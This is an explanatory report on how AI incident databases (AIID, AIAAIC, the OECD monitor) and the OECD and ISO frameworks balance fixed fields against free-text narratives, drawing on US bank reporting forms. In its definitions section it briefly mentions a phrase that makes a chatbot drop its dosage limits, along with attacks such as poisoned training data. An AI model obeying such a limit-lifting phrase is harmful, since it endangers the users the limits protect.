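# Structured and free-form reporting in AI incident databases

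## What an AI incident report is and the two ways to write one

An AI incident report describes an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system is implicated in harm. Hospitals, airlines, factories and food producers have long collected reports of their own failures to find root causes, spot trends and prevent repeats. The practice is newer in AI. *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of its March 2024 report, describes databases that depended mainly on reports from the public, volunteers for data entry and irregular donations.

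Anyone who sets up an AI incident database has to decide whether reporters should fill in fixed fields, such as the date, product name and kind of harm, or describe what happened in their own words. Many systems combine the two, and people mostly disagree about how much of each to use and who should categorize the reports.

### The terms

If a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer to double her blood-pressure dose, and she does and faints, that is an *incident*. If a pharmacist had seen the advice and stopped her, it would have been a *near miss*, an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses *hazard* for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as the chain switching the chatbot to a new model without testing its dosage answers. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone could exploit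 or trigger, whether or not harm has occurred, such as a phrase that reliably makes the chatbot drop its dosage limits.

A *report* is one account of an event by one source, so the customer's complaint and the local newspaper's article are two reports of one incident. A *schema* is the fixed list of fields that a record must or may contain, along with the kind of answer each field accepts. A simple schema might require a date, a product name and a severity, and leave the country optional. A *controlled vocabulary* is the closed list of answers a reporter can choose from for a field, such as "none", "minor", "serious" and "fatal" for severity. Many such lists end in "other", the *residual category*, for whatever the designers did not think of.

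A *narrative* is free text, such as "I asked about a pill I had missed, and it told me to take two a day from now on." A *taxonomy* is a set of categories with rules for applying them, such as a rule that fainting counts as physical harm even if the person recovers within the hour. *Coding* means assigning categories to a narrative after someone has written it. For example, an editor or a language model reads the sentence about the missed pill and files it under "physical harm" and "wrong medical advice".

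Definitions of an incident differ, sometimes within one document, over whether harm must already have happened. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency NIST, proposed two categories. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as model theft or poisoned training data, and includes any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers misuse and malfunction, and its working definition requires that the AI system "caused harm". An attempted model theft that failed at the last moment could therefore count as an incident, while the wrong dose that a pharmacist caught would not.

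### From the event to the person who uses the report

A report passes through five steps, and the choice between fields and narrative comes up at more than one of them.

1. Someone notices. It may be the customer, the pharmacist, an engineer reading logs or a journalist, and each of them knows different things about the event. Nobody has opened a form yet.
2. Someone writes. The choice first arises here, though the reporter seldom makes it. The designer of the form made it earlier, perhaps years earlier, when deciding which questions to ask and how much blank space to leave.
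3. Someone submits. Simple software can turn back a report with an empty required field. Judging whether a narrative explains anything takes a reader, human or machine.
4. A database stores and classifies the report. The choice returns, because the operator can rely on the boxes that the reporter ticked, or code the narrative, or do both. Coders can go back to old narratives with new categories. They cannot recover an answer to a question that nobody asked.
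5. Someone uses the result, and the operator must decide whether that person sees the fields, the narrative or only a summary.

Who takes the first steps also varies. In *AI Incident Collection*, another CSET explainer, Frase and Dixon distinguish mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Under mandatory reporting, a law or regulation requires organisations to report specific information about specific incidents, usually to a government agency. The records are more consistent and may include root causes, but the scheme is slow to start and inflexible, and companies fear the consequences of what they disclose. Voluntary reporting leaves the decision to people and organisations, often with guidance on what to send. It is less of a burden, but some incidents go unreported, in some cases because the organisation benefits from staying silent. Citizen reporting comes from watchdogs such as journalists,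 academics, non-profit groups and people posting on social media. It can start quickly and is likely to catch unexpected harms, but it is the messiest of the three, rarely explains how an incident happened, and produces more or fewer reports depending on public interest.

The source of a report does not determine whether it is structured or free-form. For example, a law can require a narrative, and a public website can use only tick boxes.

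The better guide is what people want from the reports, which varies. An analyst counting trends needs the same questions and the same possible answers every year. An engineer looking for a cause needs the order of events and unusual details, such as the missed pill in the pharmacy case, which a severity field would not record. Someone who has to warn other pharmacies needs to learn quickly how the failure happened, even if the explanation is incomplete, and has to consider whether describing it would also show an attacker how to cause it. A regulator enforcing the law needs names, dates and evidence, which a nervous reporter would prefer to leave out. Frase and Dixon suggest giving different readers access to different parts of the data, with summaries and trends for the public and root-cause analysis for regulators and auditors.

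They also distinguish *analyzable* data from *meaningful* data. Analyzable data are consistent and come with clear definitions, so that annotators and analysts can understand them. Meaningful data capture the essential information that the collectors need for their goals. A database can often have both, but sometimes the context that explains an event can't be neatly structured, and the designer has to give up some of one or the other.

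### Two forms that American banks file

Frase and Dixon illustrate the trade-off with US financial crime reporting. In their account, a 1970 law made financial institutions file a highly structured Currency Transaction Report (CTR) for any transaction of more than $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering one. A later amendment introduced the Suspicious Activity Report (SAR), which combines free text, many categories that the Treasury updates as trends emerge, and an option to attach pages of background. They write that the SAR is "messier and harder to use and analyze" but "much better at catching new problems and criminal activity".

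The outline holds up against official documents. Several details need correcting, and one of them affects the lesson.

The law is the Bank Secrecy Act (CSET's box has "Bank Security Act"), but the Treasury set the threshold in a regulation finalised in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The CTR covers only cash, and applies when one person's transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The form has 57 fields, including name, address and taxpayer identification number. People can avoid the report by splitting their cash into smaller deposits. The Treasury first responded to this in 1987 by keeping the same kind of form but making banks add up related transactions within a business day. *Notice to Customers*, from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects both forms, warns that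 splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime, which can bring up to five years in prison.

That trigger has not kept up with inflation. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut filings by at least 90% each year since 2014. The threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, when lawmakers of both parties were pressing for an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Some of the form's fields are also outdated or were never very useful. Filers entered a person's gender on 77% of forms in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, but about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used it.

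Congress provided for suspicious activity reporting in 1992, and the SAR replaced an older criminal referral form, according to a speech by Freis, a former director of FinCEN. It did not replace the CTR, although Frase and Dixon describe a "move to the SAR from the CTR". A bank that sees a suspicious cash deposit above $10,000 files both reports. In fiscal year 2024, financial institutions filed 20.5 million CTRs and 4.7 million SARs (FinCEN, 2025).

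Filing a SAR depends on a judgement about the transaction. Under the filing instructions from FinCEN (2026), an institution must report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction hides illegal funds, evades the reporting rules, has no apparent lawful purpose or helps someone commit a crime. The amount also matters, since the duty generally starts at $5,000, or $2,000 for businesses such as money transmitters. The filer ticks at least one box from ten groups of suspicious activity, which range from structuring (splitting deposits) to mortgage fraud. Each group ends with an "other" box and space for a description. The filer must also write a narrative explaining what was unusual. Instead of the "pages of background" in CSET's account, the filer can now attach one spreadsheet file of at most one megabyte. The bank describes any other documents in the narrative and keeps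 them.

The same instructions use two versions of a fraud to show what goes in the fields and what goes in the narrative. In the first, fraudsters imitate a chief executive's e-mail address and get the company's staff to wire out $300,000. The bank ticks the box for a cyber event against a customer and enters the fake address in a separate field, where investigators can match it against other filings. It explains how the trick worked in the narrative. In the second version, the fraudsters break into the executive's real mailbox and the bank learns no technical details. It ticks the same box and leaves the field for technical indicators blank, so a reader can learn only from the narrative how this fraud differed from the first.

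Changes to the categories have tended to start in the free text. Banks had been putting suspects' e-mail and web addresses in their narratives, and FinCEN (2012) gave these their own fields so that investigators could connect filings. The same redesign added more categories and cut the maximum narrative length from about 39,000 characters to 17,000, on the reasoning that filers would need less room. Banks also described cyberattacks in their narratives. After reviewing those narratives, FinCEN added fields for the event and its technical traces.

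Reporting on deepfakes is at an intermediate stage between free text and a dedicated box on the form. From 2023, banks increasingly reported fraud that they suspected involved AI-generated documents, images or voices. FinCEN (2024) issued an alert that described the schemes and asked banks to include a set key term in a short note field and in the narrative. This made the reports searchable without a new form. The April 2026 instructions still list no box for deepfakes.

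Official sources also support the complaint that SARs are harder to analyse. According to FinCEN's *Suggestions for Addressing Common Errors Noted in Suspicious Activity Reporting*, if the filer leaves the narrative blank, the fields show who, what, when and where, but not why the transaction was suspicious. *Bank Secrecy Act*, an older manual for US bank examiners, says that incomplete or disorganised narratives can make further analysis "difficult, if not impossible".

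Figures from IRS (2026), the US tax agency, support asking people to report what worries them, but they are much weaker evidence for free text itself. Of the criminal investigations that the agency began from suspicious activity reports (SARs) and currency transaction reports (CTRs), 89.3% started with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, although institutions file more than four CTRs for every SAR. The two forms differ in what triggers them as well as in how people fill them in. A bank files a CTR when a sum exceeds a set threshold, but it files a SAR because somebody already thought something was wrong, so a SAR with no narrative would probably still start more investigations than a CTR.

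The rigid form also has some value. According to the IRS, nearly 67% of its investigations in fiscal year 2025 had main subjects who appeared in CTRs, compared with nearly 80% for SARs, but only 11.7% of investigations began directly from any such filing. Much of the value of both forms seems to come later, when an investigator already has a name. GAO similarly found that nearly all the law enforcement agencies with direct access to CTRs considered them important, although between 2014 and 2023 agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the CTRs filed in that period.

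### What people claim for fields and for narrative

Fixed fields may protect privacy if the form leaves out identifying questions and the remaining answers do not single someone out in combination. A reporter who only ticks boxes has no room to name a neighbour or describe a rare illness. But a fixed form can also ask for identifying details. The CTR is about as rigid as a form can be, and it has fields for names, addresses and taxpayer numbers. Restricted access protects the people it identifies, because an agency needs an agreement with FinCEN before it can search the database.

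Fixed fields also let an analyst add up and compare many reports, but only those in which the relevant field is filled in. GAO could sort ten years of CTRs by industry, which nobody could do quickly with millions of free-form paragraphs. However, filers entered an industry code on only 41% of the forms in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. A count by industry describes only the forms with a code, and the rest may differ.

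The cyberattacks and deepfakes support the claim that narratives can capture a failure nobody foresaw, because banks described the new schemes before any box for them existed. It is more doubtful that only narratives can do this. A line of text beside "other" might have been enough to record the first hint, and FinCEN drew its deepfake alert from press and other open sources and from law enforcement, as well as from the filings. Someone also has to read the narratives to notice a new scheme, and FinCEN received an average of 12,870 SARs a day in fiscal year 2024.

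## How public AI incident databases store an event

The best-known public databases of AI incidents work mostly from news articles, so a journalist has usually written the narrative, for other readers, before the database receives it. The databases rarely get firsthand accounts like the narratives in suspicious activity reports, which banks write about transactions they have seen.

Three repositories record this material differently. Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) file articles under numbered incidents. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is a curated spreadsheet. The OECD's monitor collects news and labels it automatically.

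### The AI Incident Database

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AIID in late 2018 because companies were repeating the same mistakes with AI and nobody kept a shared record of them. The database opened to the public in November 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it.

The AI Incident Database stores each report as a copy of its source, separate from the editors' account of the event. Editors write that account as a numbered record, called an *incident ID*, and attach the reports to it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how a source becomes a record.

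1. Someone submits a source. Anyone may do this. The form takes the web address, title, authors, dates of publication and download, and the complete text. Software can fetch the text, but the submitter has to check it against the original and may remove only clutter such as advertisements and menus.
2. An editor decides whether the source describes an incident. There has to be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. For the causal link, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Material about a hazard or vulnerability with no qualifying event goes in as an "issue".
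3. The editor looks for an existing record. A second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's findings about the same event become further reports under the same number.
4. The editor writes the incident fields. These are a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the systems involved. A free-text note is optional.
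5. Outside groups may classify the incident under a taxonomy of their own.

A record from September 2026 shows both layers. The Australian broadcaster ABC ran a story headlined "Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated". The AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, lists the report under that headline. The incident has its own, more specific title, in which the scribe, a program that transcribes appointments, "reportedly" added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to a patient's medical record. The AIID uses "reportedly" as a matter of policy, because it records public allegations of harm and does not rule on whether they are true.

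The tags fall between free text and a fixed list, because editors pick them from a shared registry of people, companies, products and groups but can add an entry if none fits. Where they can, editors pair a specific tag with a broad one, such as "Waymo LLC" with "Automated driving system developers", so that the record is both precise and countable. They may not write "unknown". If a source doesn't name who was responsible, they use a role such as "scammers" or leave the name out. This rule is recent, and in data from May 2024 "unknown" was the fourth most common deployer, with 23 incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

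The AIID also counts near misses, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. The database therefore contains little evidence about built-in safeguards that work.

Because the database stores whole articles, its staff have been able to add fields years after the event. One editor, Khoa Lam, added titles, descriptions and alleged parties to all the existing incidents, according to a post from the AI Incident Database. System tags are less complete. New incidents should have them wherever the evidence allows, but Atherton and McGregor do not require editors to research them for old records, so a count of incidents by product will tend to miss older cases.

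The AIID held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop. In late September, the newest report on the front page was number 7977 and the newest incident was number 1697. These numbers are identifiers rather than counts, and the database retires some incident numbers when it merges duplicates. The public can read the incidents, the reports and the names of submitters, and can download a weekly copy of the data.

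### Why the AIID has no official classification

Amazon's test of a recruiting tool that ranked women lower was arguably a case of discrimination, a labour problem and a failure of training data. An official classification would have to choose one of these or rank them. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) declined to impose one. He wrote that the AIID does not offer "one canonical source of truth" because reasonable people can have good grounds for reporting or classifying the same incident differently.

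The database accommodates that disagreement by collecting several reports on an incident and by letting outside groups classify the records under their own taxonomies. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three in use. CSET's covers harms, Goals, Methods, and Failures covers technical causes, and the third comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies. An incident can have a category in each taxonomy, or in none if nobody has classified it yet.

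Since 30 May 2025 there has been a written policy on which taxonomies to admit. Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), the database assesses each proposal against seven principles:

- **Relevance:** the categories must apply to failures and hazards that the AIID contains, and must not largely duplicate an existing taxonomy.
- **Rigour:** the classifiers should have established expertise and must document how they arrived at the categories. The policy strongly prefers peer review or academic validation.
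- **Practicality:** definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and the number of categories manageable.
- **Neutrality:** the categories should be free of political bias, promote no vendor and blame none of the parties.
- **Maintenance:** the database prefers groups that will keep classifying new incidents, and taxonomies that they have already applied to the old ones.
- **Licensing:** contributors assign the work to the AIID's Creative Commons licence.
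- **Interoperability:** the taxonomy needs a machine-readable format and unique identifiers, and ideally a mapping to other major taxonomies.

The policy sets no scores or numerical thresholds, so applying it depends largely on judgement. The requirement for continuing work is probably the hardest to meet, because applying a taxonomy to more than a thousand incidents, and then to each new one, takes staff or reliable software. The neutrality rule could also exclude a taxonomy based on fault, which a lawyer might well want.

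The AIID can also support only a limited range of perspectives, since its editors decide which events to include and where one incident ends and the next begins. Every taxonomy depends on those decisions. A researcher who dislikes the harm categories can propose others, but one who thinks a fraud campaign should count as forty incidents instead of one has to go back to the reports and regroup them.

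### The AIAAIC spreadsheet

The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its scope still includes controversies. Agarwal and Nene list entries on OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4 and on ChatGPT producing gibberish. The ChatGPT entry would probably not qualify for the AIID, which excludes ordinary malfunctions that have no consequences.

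Anyone can propose an entry to AIAAIC through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. Submitters must give an email address, their real name and a brief free-text description, and the form also has a field for when the event happened or escalated. AIAAIC reviews each submission against its user guide and adds accepted cases to a Google Sheet. Each entry has a free-text headline and description, along with many category columns, including country, sector, technology, purpose and what triggered the media coverage.

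The public can filter most of those columns. When Agarwal and Nene examined the sheet in May 2024, only premium members could see the harm columns, and contributors' details were private. Keeping those details private may encourage people to submit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how few people supply the entries, as they can with the AIID. The sheet had 905 entries in May 2024. A later description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gave a total above 1,000.

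### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD launched its monitor in 2023 and changed its method in November 2024. The monitor now uses language models to make the decisions that editors make at the AIID. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that runs every day.

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
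2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated.
3. The same models label each article from its content. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them wins, so two "hazard" articles outvote one "incident" article.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as severity, harm type, country and affected stakeholders. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system selects by each outlet's rank in its own country.
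5. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to a record for four days, and the OECD warns that anything published later is likely to become a separate event. For example, coverage of a lawsuit filed a year after a crash may well become a new incident in the monitor, while the AIID adds it to the crash's record.

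The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 18,712 by the start of November, an increase of roughly 23 a day. The methodology page gives both 10 and 30 as the daily average.

Many of these are events only in a loose sense, because the models classify warnings and announcements as hazards. For example, they created two records dated 12 September 2026, one for AI executives calling for slower development and another for two of the same executives committing to it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the monitor's total number of records as a count of AI incidents.

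Each public record includes the model's reason for the label, which makes some errors easy to spot. In October 2026, a biotech company used an AI agent to guide an injection into a live mouse's brain. According to the summary, no harm was reported, but the model labelled the event an incident because of the "potential for injury or harm". The OECD's definitions classify an event with only potential harm as a hazard. The AIID does not explain most of its decisions in this way, because its editors' notes are optional.

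Older records were labelled with a weaker method. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a classifier read the sentence that mentioned the incident and the two after it, then chose labels from fixed lists. For severity, the options were death, serious physical injury, lesser or non-physical harm, and hazard. In tests, the classifier's F1 scores were 76% for severity, 67% for harmed groups and 57% for harm type. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of correct labels that the classifier found. The OECD has been relabelling the old records with the new method, but its description of that method includes no accuracy scores.

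| | AIID | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic record | A numbered incident with one or more reports | One spreadsheet entry per incident or controversy | A group of news articles on one event |
| Free text | Full source text, incident title, description, optional note | Headline, description | Title, summary, reason for the label |
| Fixed or controlled | Report type, dates, tags for parties and systems, optional taxonomies | Category columns such as country, sector and technology | Harm type, severity, industry, stakeholders and others |
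| Who fills it in | Submitters enter reports, editors write incidents, outside groups apply taxonomies | Submitters propose entries, AIAAIC reviews them | Language models |
| Public access | Incidents, reports, submitters' names, weekly download | Most columns; contributors' details private and harm data for premium members (2024) | Records and reasons for labels |
| Latest size | 6,173 reports (May 2026) | More than 1,000 entries | About 18,712 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |

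### Six fields in common

Anyone who wants to combine these collections must first match their fields. Agarwal and Nene tried this for the AIID and AIAAIC by submitting an incident to each and examining the public data. They found six compatible fields: the incident's identifier, title, description, date of occurrence, system deployer and system developer.

The AIID had one field that AIAAIC lacked, for the harmed or nearly harmed parties. AIAAIC had twelve that the AIID lacked, covering the type of entry, year of release, country, sector, system name, technology, purpose, media trigger, issue, transparency, external harms and internal harms. Neither database had enough detail to establish how severe an incident was or what caused it.

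This finding covers only the AIID's basic record, not its taxonomies. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), which compares the databases, lists AIID fields for location, sector of deployment and level of autonomy. These fields probably came from CSET's taxonomy, which includes sector today, so the information exists for incidents that somebody has classified. The AIID's editors now also tag the systems involved. These tags roughly match AIAAIC's column for system names, and counting them would bring the overlap to seven.

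Fields with the same name may not have the same meaning. The AIID dates an incident by the harmful event if possible, otherwise by the first harm, and uses a lawsuit or publication date only as a last resort. On AIAAIC's form, the date is when the matter happened *or escalated*. If a school used a faulty grading system in March and parents protested in August, the two databases could correctly record dates five months apart. A program that merged the databases by date would probably count the case twice.

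### When the narrative is a journalist's

Causes are missing more because of the sources than because of the forms. The company that built or ran the system usually holds the prompts, logs and model version that would explain a failure, and a reporter may never see them. McGregor argues that companies have the engineers and context to explain their failures but are reluctant to write the explanations down, because plaintiffs could obtain the documents in court. Many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws without calling them incidents.

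Adding a "cause" field to the AIID would not help much, because editors could fill it in only with what the article reported, and Atherton and McGregor forbid them to guess even who the developer is. If a lawyer files a brief full of invented citations and doesn't disclose the tool, the editor can tag "Generative AI systems" but must leave the developer out. Researchers can then count such filings but can't compare the products that produced them. Even a product name is uncertain evidence, since a company can change a system substantially and keep the name.

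News coverage also determines which events are recorded. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harms inside private organisations or in routine administration. Figures from May 2024 fit that expectation. *The Guardian* had supplied 143 AIID reports, more than any other outlet, and the United States accounted for 46.9% of AIAAIC's entries. Submitters also introduce bias. Four named people had contributed nearly half of the AIID's incidents. In its early days, many reports came from staff at the Partnership on AI's member organisations, which McGregor considered a major reason why Google, Facebook and Amazon ranked so high.

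The monitor's worldwide news feed should reduce the dependence on a few submitters and on English, but it still records what the press covers, and the OECD itself calls it a "media discourse monitor". The OECD's February 2026 paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share. A theme's share can fall because editors have lost interest or because another theme has grown, even if the harm continues unchanged.

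Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested what this means for someone with a specific policy question by searching both the AIID and the monitor for incidents affecting American workers. The monitor returned 600 incidents, concentrated in arts and entertainment. Ledford connects this concentration with heavy coverage of subjects such as the Hollywood strikes, and the amount of coverage does not necessarily reflect how exposed workers in each industry are. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched 3,545 articles for seven terms and read the results. The search returned well over a hundred incidents, of which 57 concerned labour. All six incidents matching "scheduling" were relevant, compared with 21 of the 44 matching "hiring".

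Part of the difficulty was that journalists framed the same event differently. Some articles on Amazon's recruiting tool blamed sexist training data, while others treated such algorithms as better than human judgement, and the coverage often left labour in the background. Storing several reports under one incident lets a researcher see this disagreement. A single summary hides it, and the monitor can also split conflicting accounts across records. In October 2026 it filed the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as an "AI-Driven Hack". A second record with the same date, about Elon Musk's warning of future AI heists, attributes the theft to human attackers "with no AI involvement". Each record may be a fair summary of the articles behind it.

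Rewriting the headline can change what an incident seems to be about. Incident 1697 in the AIID comes from a Californian district attorney's press release about a former police officer. The release's long headline concerns thousands of messages to a mistress and the illegal use of confidential police databases, and mentions neither AI nor licence plates. The AIID's title is about the officer using a Flock Safety licence-plate reader to track people. This is a sensible choice for an AI database, and the rules require it, since editors must not define an incident by a source's headline. But someone who reads only the AIID's title would think the case was mainly about the tracking technology. The AIID keeps the original text, so readers can check the title against it.

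When Ledford collected the data in August 2024, the OECD's monitor took an event's title and summary from whichever outlet had the highest web traffic rank. A model now writes both from three articles, and as the OECD relabels its older records, a title cited in 2024 may no longer be there. Counts at the AIID can also change without any new incidents, since merging two names for one company changes that company's total.

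Press coverage is good evidence for some questions, such as how people and institutions respond to AI harms. An engineer's log would contain very little about those responses. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studied them using 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 reports. It found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability, and that the response depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

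## Designing a fixed set of fields

The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository chose their fields separately and have few in common. The OECD wants to prevent the same mismatch between countries, so it published a single list of 29 fields, which it calls criteria, for governments to share. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the list and argues that aligning national schemes after they exist would be costly. The list is meant for anyone reporting an incident, from an injured customer to a government department. It is also the starting point for an international standard, so its choices, including some odd ones, may last.

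### From 88 candidates to 29 fields

The OECD team took its candidate criteria from four sources: an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, the taxonomies that outside groups apply to the AIID, an OECD portal for product recalls, and the OECD's own incident monitor. According to an annex, these sources supplied 168 criteria in total, but the team counted 88 candidates, presumably after merging duplicates.

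Ten fields, including the affected stakeholders, the sector and the country, made the list because they appear in at least three of the four sources. Another 19 were added because they supply information that those ten lack, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was. Choosing these 19 took judgement, whereas anyone could repeat the count used to select the ten. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD article, adds that feedback from policymakers and AI experts played a part.

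The counting rule works against technical questions. Product recall notices have no field for training data, and the annex lists no such field for the monitor, which relies on news articles. A question about training data could therefore appear in at most two of the four sources, so it could make the list only by judgement. Only four of the 25 candidates about a system's data and model made the list, compared with nine of the 14 for basic details such as the title and date. One of those four concerns the licence.

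The table sorts the 29 fields by the kind of answer each accepts.

| Answer format | Fields |
|---|---|
| Open text | Title (mandatory); description (mandatory); supporting material, with links and uploads (mandatory); name and version of the AI system; organisations that developed or deployed it; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |
| Choices plus open text | How the AI system is related to the incident (mandatory); submitter information (mandatory); actions taken |
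| Multiple choice, several answers allowed | Severity (mandatory); harm type (mandatory); quantification of harm; country; affected stakeholders; associated AI principles; industry; business function; usage rights; tasks of the system |
| Single choice | Breadth of deployment; maximum autonomy level |
| Checkbox with a short answer | Unintended or wrongful use; adverse impacts on human rights; link to training data; link to the AI model; link to the interaction of several AI systems |
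| Checkbox with a list | Link to critical infrastructure |
| Date | First known occurrence |

The seven mandatory fields do not include the date, the country or the name of the system. This makes sense for a witness who doesn't know which product was involved, but a complete report may then lack the details an editor would use to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

Two of the field formats look like mistakes. Severity runs from "hazard" through "incident" to "disaster", but the field allows several answers, so a reporter could tick both "incident" and "disaster". The field for quantifying harm offers categories such as "injury" and "economic losses" but has no numeric format, so a reporter could fill it in without giving a quantity.

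### Where the cause goes

The title and description are mandatory open text, and the framework sets no limit on their length. For the fields on training data, the model and interacting systems, the reporter ticks a box and may add a "short answer, limited characters". The framework leaves the character limit to whoever builds the form.

Suppose the company's engineers trace why the pharmacy chatbot told a customer to double her dose. A second AI system had looked up the tablet and returned the dose for the half-strength version. The chatbot's training examples rarely mentioned tablet strengths, so it left the strength out of its answer, and nobody noticed the mismatch. An engineer could tick all three boxes and write a fragment beside each. But the explanation depends on how the three facts connect, and the description is the natural place to show that.

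A good description from the engineer preserves the information. An analyst could then count the incidents that involved interacting systems, but would have to read the descriptions to learn how the systems interacted. If the engineer gives the causes in the three short answers and keeps the description brief, the report won't show how the causes are connected.

The limit is defensible because most members of the public can't know whether training data caused a failure, and a large empty box might lead them to guess. Perset and colleagues suggest that separate guidelines could collect causes from people with privileged access. The form already has a way to find those people, because its mandatory submitter field includes an option for those who work for the organisation that developed or provided the system. A website could show a longer question about causes to anyone who picks that option.

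One mandatory field does touch on cause. The reporter describes how the AI system is related to the incident by picking one or more of six categories or "other". Three categories involve the AI system directly: it caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act, as when a fraud detector misses a suspicious payment. The other three are overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with legal frameworks.

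These categories describe the system's role in the event, but not what went wrong inside the system. Some are also very broad. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" covers both a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Better training might help the doctor but would not prevent the surveillance. The reporter can explain any choice in words, so someone who reads the reports can tell the two cases apart, but a count of reports in the category groups them together.

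### The international standard

In spring 2025 the OECD presented its framework to the AI committee that the standards bodies ISO and IEC run jointly, and asked the committee to turn it into an international standard. The result is ISO/IEC 25870. Garris, the project's editor, described a working draft in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026. The draft had 36 data elements in five groups: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis and other. The target date for the finished standard is 19 October 2027.

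The draft is still at an early stage. In June 2026, ISO's project page listed it at stage 20.00 and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. It must still go through the committee draft, draft international standard and final draft stages, so the number of elements could change again.

The editors' guiding principle is to keep the standard compatible with the OECD's framework, so a country that adopts the OECD's list now should be able to move its records to the standard later. This also makes the OECD's weaker choices harder to undo. For example, if the standard split overreliance and intentional misuse into separate categories, someone would have to reread the old reports to reclassify them.

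According to Garris, the standard will not cover how to design or run a reporting system, who should own one, which incidents people must report, who must report them or to whom. The original proposal, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, also states that the framework is not meant for monitoring products after sale or proving that an AI system caused an incident.

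Leaving these questions to national law makes it easier for countries to agree on the fields, but it also limits what the shared fields can achieve. Suppose two countries adopt all 36 elements, and one requires reports only of deaths while the other requires reports of any injury. Although their records would have the same fields, their totals would not be comparable because they would count different kinds of incidents.

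The standard and the OECD's framework also define "incident" differently. The ISO draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm" and includes near misses, which the OECD counts as hazards. Software that moves records between the framework and the standard would have to relabel near misses.

### Two other designs

A list meant only for companies with a legal duty to report can demand more than the OECD's, which has to work for members of the public. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET brief, proposes nine components for such a list. It draws on AI databases and policy documents, and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Regulators would decide which components to collect as multiple choice, ratings or open text.

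In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) designed a set of 30 fields for sectors such as telecommunications and energy. Four hold the submitter's details and sources and are hidden from the public. According to their comparison, six of the others are in neither the AIID nor AIAAIC: the application's version, severity, causes, and separate fields for harm to property, to mental health and to human rights.

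The two designs handle causes in nearly opposite ways. Dixon and Frase would record technical factors, such as model drift (a model becoming less accurate as conditions change), separately from other factors, such as weak governance or deliberate abuse. They would also require companies to submit a model card or system card, which describes a system and its intended use, and a datasheet describing the training data. An engineer could then attach a full document instead of summarizing it in a short answer. But a company usually writes these documents before anything goes wrong, so somebody would still have to explain why the pharmacy chatbot gave the wrong dose.

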